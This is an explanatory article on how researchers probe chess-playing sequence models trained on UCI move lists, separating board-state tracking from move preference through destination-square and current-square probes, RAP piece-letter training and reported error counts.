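# Separating board-state knowledge from move preference when probing chess-playing sequence models

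## Move lists, hidden boards and what a next-move model has to know

A chess-playing sequence model is a neural network trained on written game records, which are lists of moves. Given the moves so far, it assigns a probability to each symbol that could come next. The training data never include the board. A person continuing such a list would first replay the moves to see where the pieces are, and researchers want to know whether the network does something equivalent. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) proposed using chess to study this because an ordinary program can compute the true position after any series of moves, and so can check every answer a model gives. Researchers can't do this with ordinary prose, because nobody can write down the full situation behind a paragraph.

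An obvious test of whether a model knows the board position is to name a piece and see where the model predicts it will move. A correct answer is hard to interpret because it may come from combining an accurate representation of the position with the rules, or mostly from how games with similar openings usually continue. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of chess, its notation and how the models learn.

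### The rules that matter here

White and Black take turns moving on a board of 64 squares, and White goes first. The columns, called files, run from a to h starting on White's left. The rows, called ranks, run from 1 to 8 starting on White's side. Each square's name is its file letter followed by its rank number, as in e4.

The international chess federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022) define how each piece moves. A bishop moves any distance along a diagonal, a rook along a rank or file, and a queen along any of these lines. None of them may pass over another piece. A knight jumps to one of the nearest squares that is not on its own rank, file or diagonal. The king moves one square in any direction. Pawns advance one square straight ahead, or optionally two on their first move, and capture diagonally. No piece may land on a piece of its own colour, and no move may leave the player's own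 king under attack. A move that meets all these conditions is legal, even if it is a bad move.

Two boards that look identical can allow different moves, because castling and en passant depend on the history of the game as well as on the pieces in view. In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook and the rook crosses to the king's other side. A player who has already moved the king or that rook can no longer castle with that rook. An en passant capture takes a pawn that has just advanced two squares and landed beside an enemy pawn, and it is allowed only on the next move.

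### Two ways of writing a move

Suppose White moves a bishop from f1 to b5. UCI notation writes the current square and then the destination square, giving f1b5. Standard algebraic notation (SAN), which most chess books use, writes the piece letter and then the destination, giving Bb5. Meyer-Kahlen's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* describes UCI notation as the move format of a protocol that Meyer-Kahlen designed with Rudolf Huber. A chess engine uses this protocol to exchange commands with the program that displays the board.

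| Move | UCI | SAN | UCI as tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop from f1 to b5 | f1b5 | Bb5 | f1, b5 |
| Knight from b1 to d2, where a knight on f3 could also go | b1d2 | Nbd2 | b1, d2 |
| White castles on the king's side | e1g1 | O-O | e1, g1 |
| Pawn moves from e7 to e8 and becomes a queen | e7e8q | e8=Q | e7, e8, q |

The knight move in the table shows how the systems differ. When two knights can reach the same square, SAN needs an extra letter or number to tell them apart. Under the *PGN Reference*, which defines the text format for storing games, this character is left out if one of the knights cannot legally move because it shields its king from attack. Writing SAN correctly therefore requires knowing the position. Wen, Tang and Anderson (2025) chose UCI over SAN for *ChessQA*, a benchmark of chess questions for language models, because a UCI move is spelled the same way on every board.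 Toshniwal and colleagues had a further reason for choosing UCI. A SAN record that breaks off after the letter B does not show which of White's two bishops is about to move, whereas a UCI record that breaks off after f1 identifies the piece.

UCI also omits the name of the moving piece and the marks for captures and checks, all of which SAN normally includes. It records castling only as the king's start and end squares, so when White castles kingside, the reader has to infer that the rook moved from h1 to f1. A model trained on UCI has to infer all this from the earlier moves.

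### Tokens and next-token training

Sequence models handle text in units called tokens. Toshniwal and colleagues made each square name a single token, so f1b5 becomes two tokens, f1 and b5, and a promotion takes a third for the new piece. Their vocabulary has 77 tokens: the 64 squares, six piece letters, four letters for promotions, and three symbols that mark the start of a game, its end and empty padding. The six piece letters appear only in training variants that add them to plain UCI games. The researchers tried a separator between moves but dropped it, because performance held up without it and shorter sequences trained faster.

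This choice of tokens creates a pause in the middle of every move, between the current square and the destination, where an experimenter can read off the model's prediction. Other chess models have no such pause. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) gives each whole move one token, from a fixed set of 20,480 combinations of start square, destination square and promotion. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a model that splits a move into separate fields for start, destination, piece type and promotion, arguing that a flat list of move strings hides what Nf3 and Nd2 have in common. The model in *Chessformer* (2026) takes the squares of the board as input instead of the moves. Such a network may play well, but it doesn't have to work out the position, because its input already contains it.

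Training works by prediction and correction. The network reads a recorded game from left to right and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Write the tokens of a game as x₁, x₂, …, x_T. Training adjusts the network's internal parameters to reduce the loss

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the tokens that really came next had high probability. If the record continues with b5 and the network gave b5 a probability of 0.5, that step contributes about 0.69 to the sum. At a probability of 0.05 it contributes about 3.0, and the correction is larger. Toshniwal and colleagues trained a transformer this way, a network that can consult every earlier token when it predicts the next. They borrowed the 12-layer design of the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, started it from scratch, and gave it at most 200,000 games.

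Only the recorded token counts as right at each step. If the bishop went to b5 in the game, c4 counts as wrong for that step even if it was a good alternative, just as a square the bishop could never reach does. Over many games, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the data, so moves that strong players never choose and moves that the rules forbid both end up with probabilities close to zero. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) conclude in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that next-token training on high-quality games gives a model no way to tell illegal moves from strategically bad ones. A network may still learn the difference indirectly if following the rules is an efficient way to predict millions of moves, but the training target does not require it.

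### One position and what it demands

Toshniwal and colleagues illustrate their tests with a game that begins

e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6

or, in SAN, e4 e5 Nf3 Nc6 d4 h6. Each entry is one turn by one side, which chess programmers call a ply. It is now White's turn, and in the actual game White played f1b5.

White has pawns on d4 and e4, and its knight from g1 is on f3. Black has pawns on e5 and h6 and a knight on c6. All other pieces and pawns are on their starting squares. Neither side has captured anything or lost the right to castle, and no en passant capture is available.

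The model receives twelve tokens and none of that description. To continue the game reliably it has to do four things:

1. Know whose turn it is. Six moves have gone by, so White is next.
2. Locate the pieces of both colours. The bishop on f1 is a good test, because f1 does not occur in the record at all. The bishop is there because it started there and has not moved, and the starting position is itself something the model was never shown.
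3. Apply the rules. The e-pawn's first move opened a diagonal for the bishop, which can now go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6.
4. Choose among the legal moves. White has 36 of them here, five with this bishop, and the record contains one.

### Three kinds of knowledge, three kinds of error

The first two demands concern the *board state*: which piece stands on each square, whose turn it is, castling rights and en passant status. FEN, a one-line text description of a complete chess position, records all of this. Walker and Lyons also count FEN's two move counters as part of the state, but these are used for draw rules and move numbering and don't affect how pieces move. *State tracking* means working out the current board state from the moves played so far.

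*Rules* are the general facts about how pieces move. They hold in every game, while the board state changes with every move. *Move preference*, or strategy, is the model's tendency, learned from its training games, to expect some legal moves over others. Training the same network on beginners' games should shift its preferences, but the rules and the true position after any given list of moves would stay the same.

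Suppose the model has read the six moves and then the token f1, and its top prediction is g2, where White already has a pawn. Toshniwal and colleagues read this as a sign that the model may not be tracking the pawn, which would be a board-state error. They interpret a prediction of g1 similarly. A bishop can't move sideways, so the model may not be tracking that the piece on f1 is a bishop.

Predicting h3 would be the typical rules error. The square lies on the bishop's diagonal, just beyond g2, and a model that had the pawn in the right place could still predict it if it had not learned that bishops cannot jump. But a model that had learned the rules perfectly and lost track of the pawn would make the same prediction, so a single wrong square is seldom enough to identify the cause of the error.

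Moving the bishop to a6 is legal, but it loses the bishop to the pawn on b7 for nothing. If the model predicts a6, this does not show that the model has misplaced a piece, only that its preference is a poor match for competent play.

### Two ways to probe a model

A probe tests whether a model has a particular piece of information, rather than how well it performs overall. One method uses the model's ordinary input. The experimenter supplies the opening moves of a game, called the *prefix*, adds a single *prompt token* as the question, and reads the probabilities for the next token. If a bishop stands on f1, the prompt f1 tests where the model predicts it will go. A piece letter can be used to test where the model places a piece now, provided that training has given such letters a meaning. This method requires no additional training once the model is finished, but the vocabulary limits what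 the experimenter can ask, and the answers come from the same output that the model uses to predict play.

The other way is to examine the network's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a token. A researcher can train a separate classifier, usually a simple one, to read a property from them. Belinkov (2021) reviews this method and its shortcomings in *Probing Classifiers*. A linear probe multiplies the activations h by a table of learned weights W, adds a constant b, and turns the result into a prediction: ŷ = g(Wh + b). For chess, Balogh and Jelasity train one to sort each of the 64 squares into 13 classes, one for each of the six piece types in each colour and one for the empty square. Such a probe can predict what is on every square at once without asking the model for a move.

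Toshniwal (2022), in *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking*, points out that a probing classifier's high score may reflect what the classifier learned during its own training, and that the model may not use even real information in its activations to make predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. Partly for such reasons, and because activations differ between models, *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) argues for testing the model's outputs instead. Prompts and classifiers can fail in different ways, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than a high score on either.

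### Why the separation matters

The claim being tested is that a network trained only on symbols tracks a world it never sees. A score is weak evidence for or against this claim if it can change with how expected the moves are. Walker and Lyons note that human games cover only a narrow and strategically meaningful part of legal chess, and a model may do well on them by relying on memorised openings or familiar piece arrangements. Balogh and Jelasity, following earlier work by Vafa and colleagues, warn that even a completely wrong model can reach high next-token accuracy. Legality can also mislead if something outside the model enforces it. The evaluation in *CHSM8* scores only moves that a chess library has already found legal, so the absence of illegal moves there is no evidence about what the network has learned.

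The running example position shows the distortion in both directions. A model that had learned only that bishops tend to go from f1 to b5 or c4 early in the game would give a legal answer here, and often the right one, without representing the pawn on g2. Conversely, a model that represented the board perfectly and applied all the rules, but had no move preferences, would choose evenly among the bishop's five legal squares and output b5 one time in five.

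## How a destination-square prediction mixes board knowledge with move preference

In a destination-square probe, a model is given a game prefix and the square of one piece, and predicts where that piece will move. Toshniwal and colleagues, who proposed the probe, acknowledged that it "to some extent conflates" knowledge of the board with knowledge of strategy. Writing the prediction as a formula shows where the two combine.

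### A sum over possible boards

A model that has read a long list of moves may be unsure of the position. Let b stand for one possible board state, s for the prompted square and d for a destination. The probability of each destination is then

P(d | prefix, s) = Σ_b P(b | prefix) × P(d | b, s).

The first factor, P(b | prefix), is the weight the model gives to board b after the moves it has read. The moves of a chess game fix the position completely, so perfect state tracking means a weight of 1 on the true board and 0 on every other. The second factor is the probability that the piece on s goes to d, supposing that b is the position. In the ideal case it has two ingredients of its own:

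P(d | b, s) = L(d, b, s) × w(d, b, s) / Σ_d′ L(d′, b, s) × w(d′, b, s).

Here L is 1 if the rules allow the move on board b and 0 otherwise, and w is the strength of the model's preference for the move. A model without preferences has the same w for every move. A model that has learned the rules imperfectly has values of L between 0 and 1.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, describe prediction in similar terms for any process with hidden states. A predictor has to learn how the process works and infer from the symbols so far which state the process is in. They call a probability distribution over the hidden states a belief state, and they could read belief states from the activations of transformers trained on small artificial processes.

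The formula describes only the network's output, and a chess network does not have to contain anything like a list of weighted boards to produce it. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) includes a proof that next-token training does not guarantee a belief state. A network can predict the next token even if the internal summary that feeds its output lacks information needed for later predictions.

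The formula also leaves out two complications that further mix board knowledge with move preference. In the training games, the starting square of a move always holds a piece that can move, so the prompt f1 is itself a clue about the board. A model's preferences may also depend on how the game has gone so far, such as how well the players have played, as well as on the current position.

### A wrong board with a right answer

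In the running example, White's d-pawn has advanced from d2 to d4, and the bishop on f1 can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. A model might place this pawn on d3 with full confidence, as if it had advanced only one square, and have everything else right. On that board, the pawn blocks the bishop's diagonal, and the bishop's only legal move is to e2. That move is also legal on the true board, so a score based on legality counts the answer as correct even though the model's position never occurred in the game.

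Suppose instead that the model gives 30 percent weight to the wrong board and 70 percent to the true board, and strongly prefers b5 on the true board. The numbers below are invented, except those in the last column, which follow from the formula.

| Destination | Probability if the pawn is on d4 (weight 0.7) | Probability if the pawn is on d3 (weight 0.3) | Overall prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| b5 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.490 |
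| e2 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.335 |
| c4 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.105 |
| d3 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.056 |
| a6 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.014 |

The top answer remains b5, the move White played, until the weight on the wrong board passes about 39 percent. Above that, the top answer is e2, which is not the move White played but is still legal. The top answer is therefore legal however much weight this wrong board gets.

You cannot work out the other two columns from the last column alone. A model that was certain of the true board and preferred b5 at 0.490, e2 at 0.335 and so on would produce exactly the same output. Any prediction that falls entirely on legal squares can likewise be attributed to perfect board knowledge and a suitable set of preferences.

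Shai and colleagues give a small example of the same problem. A process repeatedly produces 0, then 1, then a random choice of 0 or 1. An observer who has just seen 0 and then 1 knows that the random digit comes next, and gives each digit a probability of one half. An observer who has seen nothing also gives each digit one half. Their forecasts are identical, although only the first observer knows where the process is in its cycle.

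Prompting for several pieces after the same prefix helps, because the weights on the boards stay the same while the piece changes. The knight on f3 could reveal the misplaced pawn, since it can move to d4 on the wrong board, where the square is empty, but not on the true board, where White's own pawn occupies it. However, the move is a blunder on the wrong board because Black's pawn on e5 could take the knight for nothing. A model with sensible preferences would therefore rarely rank d4 first, and its top prediction would usually not reveal the error.

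### How much of the board a correct answer tests

Under FIDE's rules, five of the 64 squares decide whether f1b5 is legal. The square f1 must hold a white bishop or queen. The squares e2, d3 and c4 must be empty, and b5 must not hold a white piece.

The move must also leave White's king safe, so its legality depends on the king's own square and 13 others. Each of the 13 matters only if the model wrongly places a black piece there that would attack the king, such as a bishop on b4 or a knight on c2. The model could be wrong about any one of the remaining 45 squares and f1b5 would still be legal. It could even have missed all three of Black's moves, because the bishop can also go to b5 with Black's pieces in their starting positions.

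Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, constructed an extreme case of this weakness. In their variant of Connect-4, two players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full, and a move is legal as long as its column has room. A model that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board, yet on a grid with 1,000 rows its predicted move is valid in more than 99 percent of states. They also proved that a model whose allowed next tokens are exactly right in every state has recovered the whole system, but a model that is only nearly right about the next token may still be far from recovering it.

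The same thing happens in trained networks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello and trained it further to output the board. When its board was wrong, the legal moves on that board often matched those on the true board exactly. They suggest that the network recovers just enough of the position to determine which moves are legal. In chess, *Tracking World States with Language Models* reports a similar result for OpenAI's GPT-4o. As games got longer, its written reconstructions of the board got much worse, while the probability of a legal next move stayed close to one.

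### The 2021 experiment

Toshniwal and colleagues took their games from Millionbase, a free collection of about 2.9 million good-quality games. They removed duplicates, games with fewer than 10 moves and games with more than 150, which left about 2.5 million. From these they drew 200,000 training games at random, with smaller subsets of 50,000 and 15,000. They trained a separate network of about 85 million parameters on each set.

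The researchers took the test positions from another 50,000 games. They prepared 1,000 prefixes of 51 to 100 moves, counting each side's turn as one move, and checked that none appeared in the training data. In chess books, these are usually numbered moves 26 to 50, well past the opening, so the model could not get the answer directly from a memorised opening sequence. The researchers prompted only for pieces other than pawns, because pawns have few options.

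The probe has two variants. In the played-piece variant, which the paper calls End-Actual, the prompt is the square of the piece that the player moved next, which is f1 in the running example. In the other-piece variant, End-Other, the prompt is the square of a different, randomly chosen piece that could legally have moved. This might be f3, from which the knight can go to d2, g1, h4, g5 or e5. Both variants use the same 1,000 prefixes, so the model has the same moves from which to work out the position, and only the final token differs.

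The researchers scored the predictions in three ways. *Exact-move accuracy* is how often the model's top answer is the square the piece moved to in the game. For the prompt f1, only b5 counts. This score can be computed only for the piece that was played, since the game does not show where the other piece would have gone. *Legal-move accuracy* is how often the top answer is a legal destination in the true position, so any of the bishop's five squares counts.

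*R-Precision* is the share of the model's top R answers that are legal, where R is the number of legal squares. The bishop has five legal squares, so R is 5. If the model's top five answers were b5, c4, e2, g2 and d3, four would be legal and the R-Precision would be 80 percent. Unlike legal-move accuracy, R-Precision gives some indication of whether the model has found all the legal squares or only one.

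These are the results, in percent, for the networks trained on plain UCI games:

| Training games | Legal-move accuracy, played piece | Legal-move accuracy, other piece | R-Precision, played piece | R-Precision, other piece | Exact-move accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0 | 65.5 | 61.1 | 57.7 | 26.7 |
| 50,000 | 92.9 | 85.8 | 80.6 | 78.5 | 42.2 |
| 200,000 | 97.7 | 91.9 | 85.6 | 83.8 | 52.0 |

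A program that knew the board and the rules perfectly but chose at random among the legal squares would have an exact-move accuracy of 19.6 percent, which implies roughly five legal choices per prompt. The network trained on 200,000 games scored 52.0 percent, so it must have learned a good deal about which legal moves players choose.

Exact-move accuracy also mixes board knowledge with preference, because choosing a good move depends on knowing the position. When Toshniwal and colleagues limited the attention of the network trained on 50,000 games to the 50 most recent tokens, its legal-move accuracy for the played piece fell from 92.9 to 86.0 percent, and its exact-move accuracy fell from 42.2 to 35.8 percent. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, points out that an ordinary chess program stores the board explicitly, but researchers have to show that a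 language model keeps track of the pieces before they can assess its strategy.

At 200,000 games, legal-move accuracy is 97.7 percent for the played piece but 91.9 percent for another piece after the same prefixes. That is 23 illegal answers per 1,000 for the played piece and 81 for the other. A larger, 24-layer network trained on the same games narrowed the gap, scoring 98.2 and 94.6 percent.

R-Precision is lower than legal-move accuracy in both variants. Toshniwal and colleagues expected this, because the training games contain meaningful moves rather than all the legal ones. A legal but poor move can have such a low probability that a slight error elsewhere ranks an illegal square above it. In the invented example, the bishop's move to a6 has a probability of only 0.014. Suppose the model also gave a weight of 2 percent to a board with no pawn on g2, and on that board would certainly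 move the bishop to g2. Then g2 would rank above a6, and R-Precision would drop to 80 percent. A model with the same uncertainty about g2 but a stronger preference for a6 would still score 100 percent. R-Precision therefore covers more of the legal squares than the top answer does, but it also varies with move preference.

The variants differ by 5.8 percentage points in legal-move accuracy but only 1.8 in R-Precision. This may mean that the network can identify a similar share of the legal squares for either piece, and that preference mainly helps it rank a legal square first when the piece is about to move. This evidence is only suggestive, though, because the two sets of prompts also contain different mixes of pieces.

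Newer models trained on more games make fewer illegal moves. In 2026, Balogh and Jelasity used the same tokens and network design and let their models choose whole moves in unseen games. After next-token training on 500,000 Millionbase games, 96.4 percent of the moves were legal, compared with 99.85 percent with 16 million games from the website Lichess. These numbers are not directly comparable with the 2021 ones, because the newer models also had to choose which piece to move.

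### Which illegal squares the network predicted

Toshniwal and colleagues sorted the illegal predictions into four types. The running example can illustrate three of them:

- An *unreachable* square is one that no kind of piece could reach from the prompted square, such as e4 from f1. Every network made fewer than five of these errors.
- A *wrong-piece-type* error, which the paper calls a syntax error, is a move that some piece could make but not the one on the prompted square. Moving the bishop from f1 to g1 is an example.
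- A *blocked-path* error is a move that another piece prevents, such as the bishop's move past the g2 pawn to h3.
- A *king-in-check* error, "pseudo legal" in the paper, is a move that follows the piece's normal pattern but leaves the player's own king under attack.

The counts below are for the plain UCI networks, out of 1,000 prompts in each variant.

| Training games | Variant | Wrong piece type | Blocked path | King left in check |
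|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | Played piece | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 15,000 | Other piece | 173 | 90 | 80 |
| 50,000 | Played piece | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 50,000 | Other piece | 15 | 54 | 72 |
| 200,000 | Played piece | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| 200,000 | Other piece | 4 | 26 | 49 |

Wrong-piece-type errors almost disappear with more training games, and they are about equally common in both variants. By 200,000 games, the network nearly always predicts a move that fits how the piece on the prompted square moves, even when the player moved a different piece. This is fairly good evidence that the network tracks what type of piece is there, although a queen can move like a rook or a bishop, so mistaking a queen for either one would not show up as an error.

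The other two types decline more slowly and account for nearly all of the gap between the variants. To avoid these errors, the network has to combine the positions of several pieces. A blocked-path error can come from either a misplaced piece or an unlearned rule, and the counts do not show which.

### Why the other piece was harder

Toshniwal and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the extra errors in the other-piece variant. One is that some of these prompts have no sensible answer. In one of their examples, Black's king is in check and the prompt is the black queen's square, c8. The queen's only legal move is to c7, where it can be captured, but the network predicted c6. In a milder case from the running example, White's rook on h1 can only go to g1, a pointless move that also gives up castling on that side. Players seldom make such moves, so they are rare in the network's training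 data.

The formula shows how a hidden board error can become visible. In the earlier example, the true board had a weight of 0.7 and the model's favourite move there had a probability of 0.7, which gave b5 a total of 0.49. Suppose that for another piece the true board offers five equally unattractive moves, so each gets 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If the wrong board, with its weight of 0.3, allows one attractive move that has a probability of 1 there but is illegal on the true board, that move becomes the top prediction with 0.30. The model's uncertainty about the position is the same as before, but its top prediction is now illegal.

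The lower score might therefore be the more accurate measure of board knowledge, because move preference does less to hide uncertainty about the board. But it might also be too low, since a network could track the position correctly and still handle these prompts badly because they are so unlike its training data. Legal-move accuracy can't distinguish between these two explanations.

Another possibility is that the network may be imitating legal play instead of learning general rules for clear paths and safe kings. If so, it should do best where its training games offer many similar moves to copy. The blocked-path errors fit this explanation. With 200,000 training games, the network made 3 such errors on 355 rook prompts when the rook was the piece played, and 17 on 267 when it was not. Those 14 extra errors make up most of the total increase from 10 to 26. The blocked moves it predicted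 were also considerably longer on average than the legal ones. A rook that is about to move usually has an open line, so predicting a long move along it is often safe, while an idle rook is more likely to be hemmed in.

Balogh and Jelasity provide more direct evidence for imitation. They took their network trained on 16 million Lichess games, the one with 99.85 percent legal moves, and played it from given opening sequences against an opponent that moved at random. When the openings came from the training games, the network eventually made an invalid prediction, either an illegal move or a false announcement that the game was over, in 10.7 percent of games. When the openings were 60 random legal moves, 30 by each side, it did so in 49.5 percent. A network that had learned the rules in general form and tracked the board equally well in both cases should not have been affected so much. Balogh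 and Jelasity conclude that such networks appear reliable partly because they steer towards familiar, strategically good moves. However, unfamiliar openings may also make the board harder to track, so the result does not separate failures to apply the rules from failures to track the position.

The remaining explanation is that the two variants used different pieces. Kings were the piece in 130 of the 1,000 played-piece prompts and 318 of the other-piece prompts, and king moves are particularly likely to end in check. Toshniwal and colleagues sorted the king-in-check errors at 200,000 games by whether the king was already in check and whether the king was the piece being moved. Their totals leave out prompts where the network made a different type of error.

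| Situation | Errors, played piece | Errors, other piece |
|---|---|---|
| King in check, king moves | 1 of 27 | 2 of 20 |
| King in check, another piece moves | 7 of 26 | 16 of 33 |
| King not in check, king moves | 4 of 101 | 31 of 296 |
| King not in check, another piece moves | 0 of 835 | 0 of 619 |

As a rough estimate from these figures, the mix of other-piece prompts would have produced about 21 errors instead of 12 if the network had kept its played-piece error rate in each situation. It actually made 49. The additional king prompts therefore explain roughly a quarter of the increase, and the rest comes from higher error rates within the same kinds of situation. For example, when the king was not in check and had to move, the error rate rose from about 4 to 10 percent. The estimate is imprecise because the numbers are small, but it leaves much of the increase to the other two explanations.

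The mix of pieces does not explain the increase in blocked-path errors. The other-piece prompts contained fewer rooks and queens, which have the longest paths, and more kings, which move only one square at a time unless they castle. At the played-piece error rates, this mix would have produced about 8 blocked-path errors, slightly fewer than the 10 in the played-piece variant, but the network made 26.

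Toshniwal and colleagues describe legal-move accuracy as testing "just the model's understanding of chess rules and the board state". Scoring by legality does not penalise a model for predicting c4 when the player chose b5, but the prediction is still the model's top-ranked square, which depends partly on move preference. Preference can raise a legal square above the alternatives that a wrong board would suggest, as in the d3-pawn example, or raise an illegal square above the legal ones when the legal moves are all unattractive. To reduce this influence, the researchers had to ask where a piece stands now instead of where it will go.

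## Asking the model where a piece stands now

Plain UCI games give an experimenter no way to ask the model where a given type of piece stands. Each move begins with a square, so a prompt can name a square and leave the model to predict a destination, but the notation doesn't name the piece being moved. Toshniwal and colleagues' vocabulary includes piece letters, such as P for a pawn and N for a knight, but a model that was never trained on them would respond to them almost arbitrarily. The researchers therefore changed the training games.

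### Piece letters in a random share of moves

Randomly annotated piece type (RAP) training puts the letter of the moving piece before its current square in a random share p of the training moves. The knight move g1f3 then appears as N, g1, f3 in some games and as g1, f3 in the rest. The token after a letter is always the square of a piece of that type, so the network can lower its loss by learning where each type of piece stands. Both colours share the same letters, so the network also has to work out whose turn it is.

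During testing, the moves in the prefix carry no letters. The experimenter adds a single letter at the end, so the running example becomes

e2 e4 e7 e5 g1 f3 b8 c6 d2 d4 h7 h6 N

and the next token should be f3 or b1, where White's knights stand. A prediction of g1 would suggest that the network had missed the knight's move to f3. A prediction of c6, the square of a black knight, would suggest that it had confused the two sides.

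The researchers also trained a variant in which every move has its letter, in testing as well as in training. This is how the third, fourth and fifth moves of the running example could look in each notation:

| Notation | Training | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain UCI | g1, f3, b8, c6, d2, d4 | g1, f3, b8, c6, d2, d4 |
| RAP, p = 15 percent | g1, f3, N, b8, c6, d2, d4 | g1, f3, b8, c6, d2, d4 |
| RAP, p = 100 percent | N, g1, f3, N, b8, c6, P, d2, d4 | g1, f3, b8, c6, d2, d4 |
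| Always annotated | N, g1, f3, N, b8, c6, P, d2, d4 | N, g1, f3, N, b8, c6, P, d2, d4 |

With the always-annotated notation, the test prompt is P e2 e4 P e7 e5 N g1 f3 N b8 c6 P d2 d4 P h7 h6 N. This makes the question easier because the network can find the knight on f3 by looking back to White's last N and reading where that move ended, as long as nothing has captured the knight since. In the RAP test, it has to recognise the piece on f3 as a knight because it came from g1, and trace pieces this way through the whole game. In both tests, finding the knight on b1 depends on knowing the starting position, because that knight has not moved.

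### Why SAN cannot pose the question

SAN puts a piece letter at the front of most moves, but it can't replace RAP here because a destination follows the letter. In the running position, a SAN record that breaks off after B could continue to any of ten squares: five for the bishop on f1, and d2, e3, f4, g5 or h6 for the bishop on c1. A prediction of b5 would show where the network predicts a bishop will go, but not where any bishop stands. The prompt B in SAN is therefore another destination-square probe, and a vaguer one than f1 in UCI because it covers both bishops.

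SAN adds an extra character to a move such as Nbd2 only when the move would otherwise be ambiguous, and that usually gives only the file or rank of the piece's current square. RAP puts SAN's piece letter before the squares in UCI order, so the full current square comes right after the letter.

### How often to insert a letter

Toshniwal and colleagues tried values of 5, 15, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent for p and compared them by perplexity on games set aside for validation. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, is e raised to the power of the average loss. The researchers calculated it per move, so a perplexity of 8 means the network was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely moves. The best value was 25 percent with 15,000 and 50,000 training games, and 15 percent with 200,000.

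The researchers explain the choice as a balance between giving the network enough practice with letters and keeping the training games similar to the letter-free games in the test. Even at 15 percent, the mismatch is considerable. An 80-move training prefix contains 12 letters on average and has about a two-in-a-million chance of containing none, whereas every test prefix contains none. At 100 percent, every training move has a letter, and the network's perplexity was too high for the researchers to include in their graph.

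They chose p by how well the network predicts ordinary moves, not by scores on the current-square probe. Another value might have raised those scores, particularly for the smaller training sets.

Calculating perplexity for a RAP network requires a correction. At the start of each move, the network should give the piece letters a combined probability of about p, since that is how often a letter came next in training. The validation games contain no letters, so this probability is wasted on tokens that cannot occur there. The researchers therefore masked the letters, which means removing them from the output and scaling up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 1. If q(x) is the network's original probability for token x, the corrected value is

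q′(x) = q(x) / (1 − q(all piece letters)).

If the model puts 15 percent of its probability on the letters at the start of a move, masking them multiplies every square's probability by 1/0.85, or about 1.18. With 200,000 training games, the RAP network had a perplexity of 7.4 after masking, against 7.7 for the plain UCI network. Without masking, the RAP figure would have been about 8.7, and the network would have looked worse than the UCI one only because it assigned probability to letters that never appeared. Masking does not change the order of the squares.

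### The two variants and their scores

The current-square probe has two variants, played-type and other-type, which the paper calls Start-Actual and Start-Other. In the played-type variant, the prompt is the letter of the piece the player moved next, which is B in the running example because White played f1b5. In the other-type variant, the prompt is the letter of another type of piece that could legally have moved, such as N. Each variant has 1,000 prompts, which again exclude pawns and follow prefixes of 51 to 100 moves.

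For the prompt B, exact-move accuracy counts only f1 as correct, the square of the bishop that actually moved. For legal-move accuracy, either f1 or c1 is correct, because both bishops can move. R-Precision measures how many of the network's top two answers are f1 or c1. A square counts only if the piece on it has a legal move, so the prompt R has one correct answer, h1, even though White also has a rook on a1. Exact-move accuracy is again unavailable in the other-type variant.

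The formula for destination predictions can be adapted to show why move preference has less influence here. With t for the piece type in the prompt, the probability of each square s is

P(s | prefix, t) = Σ_b P(b | prefix) × P(s | b, t).

The last factor is the probability that the piece about to move stands on s, given position b and piece type t. If only one piece of that type can move on board b, this factor is 1 for its square, whatever the network's preferences. For example, late in a game the network might give 70 percent weight to a board with White's queen on d3 and 30 percent to an otherwise identical board with the queen on c2. If the queen is equally likely to be the next piece to move on both boards, the prompt Q gives d3 a probability of 0.7 and c2 a probability of 0.3. The quality of the queen's moves does not affect this split, though it would affect every number in a destination-square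 probe.

Most prompts in the test probably had only one correct square, because a program that picked at random among the correct squares would have an exact-move accuracy of 86.0 percent. If no prompt had more than two correct squares, about 72 percent must have had only one. In the destination-square probe, the same random choice would have an accuracy of 19.6 percent.

### How well the networks located pieces

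These are the legal-move accuracies in percent:

| Training games | RAP, played type | RAP, other type | Always annotated, played type | Always annotated, other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 91.3 | 89.3 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| 50,000 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 200,000 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 |

Each score comes from 1,000 prompts, so one error lowers it by 0.1 percentage points. The standard error of an accuracy a measured on n prompts is √(a(1 − a)/n). This gives a 95 percent margin of about 1.7 points for 91.3 percent and 0.8 points for 98.2 percent. The formula is unreliable when there are almost no errors, but an exact binomial calculation still works. Zero errors in 1,000 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.4 percent, and four errors with a true rate between 0.1 and 1.0 percent. These margins reflect only the choice of test prompts. Retraining the network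 from a different random start could also change the scores.

The improvement with more training games is much larger than these margins. For the played type, the RAP network makes 87 errors after training on 15,000 games, 18 after 50,000, and none after 200,000. The differences between the two variants are much less certain. Toshniwal and colleagues write that tracking is typically slightly better for the type that moves next, but the 2.0-point gap at 15,000 games is within sampling error, the gap at 50,000 favors the other type, and the gap at 200,000 is four errors against none.

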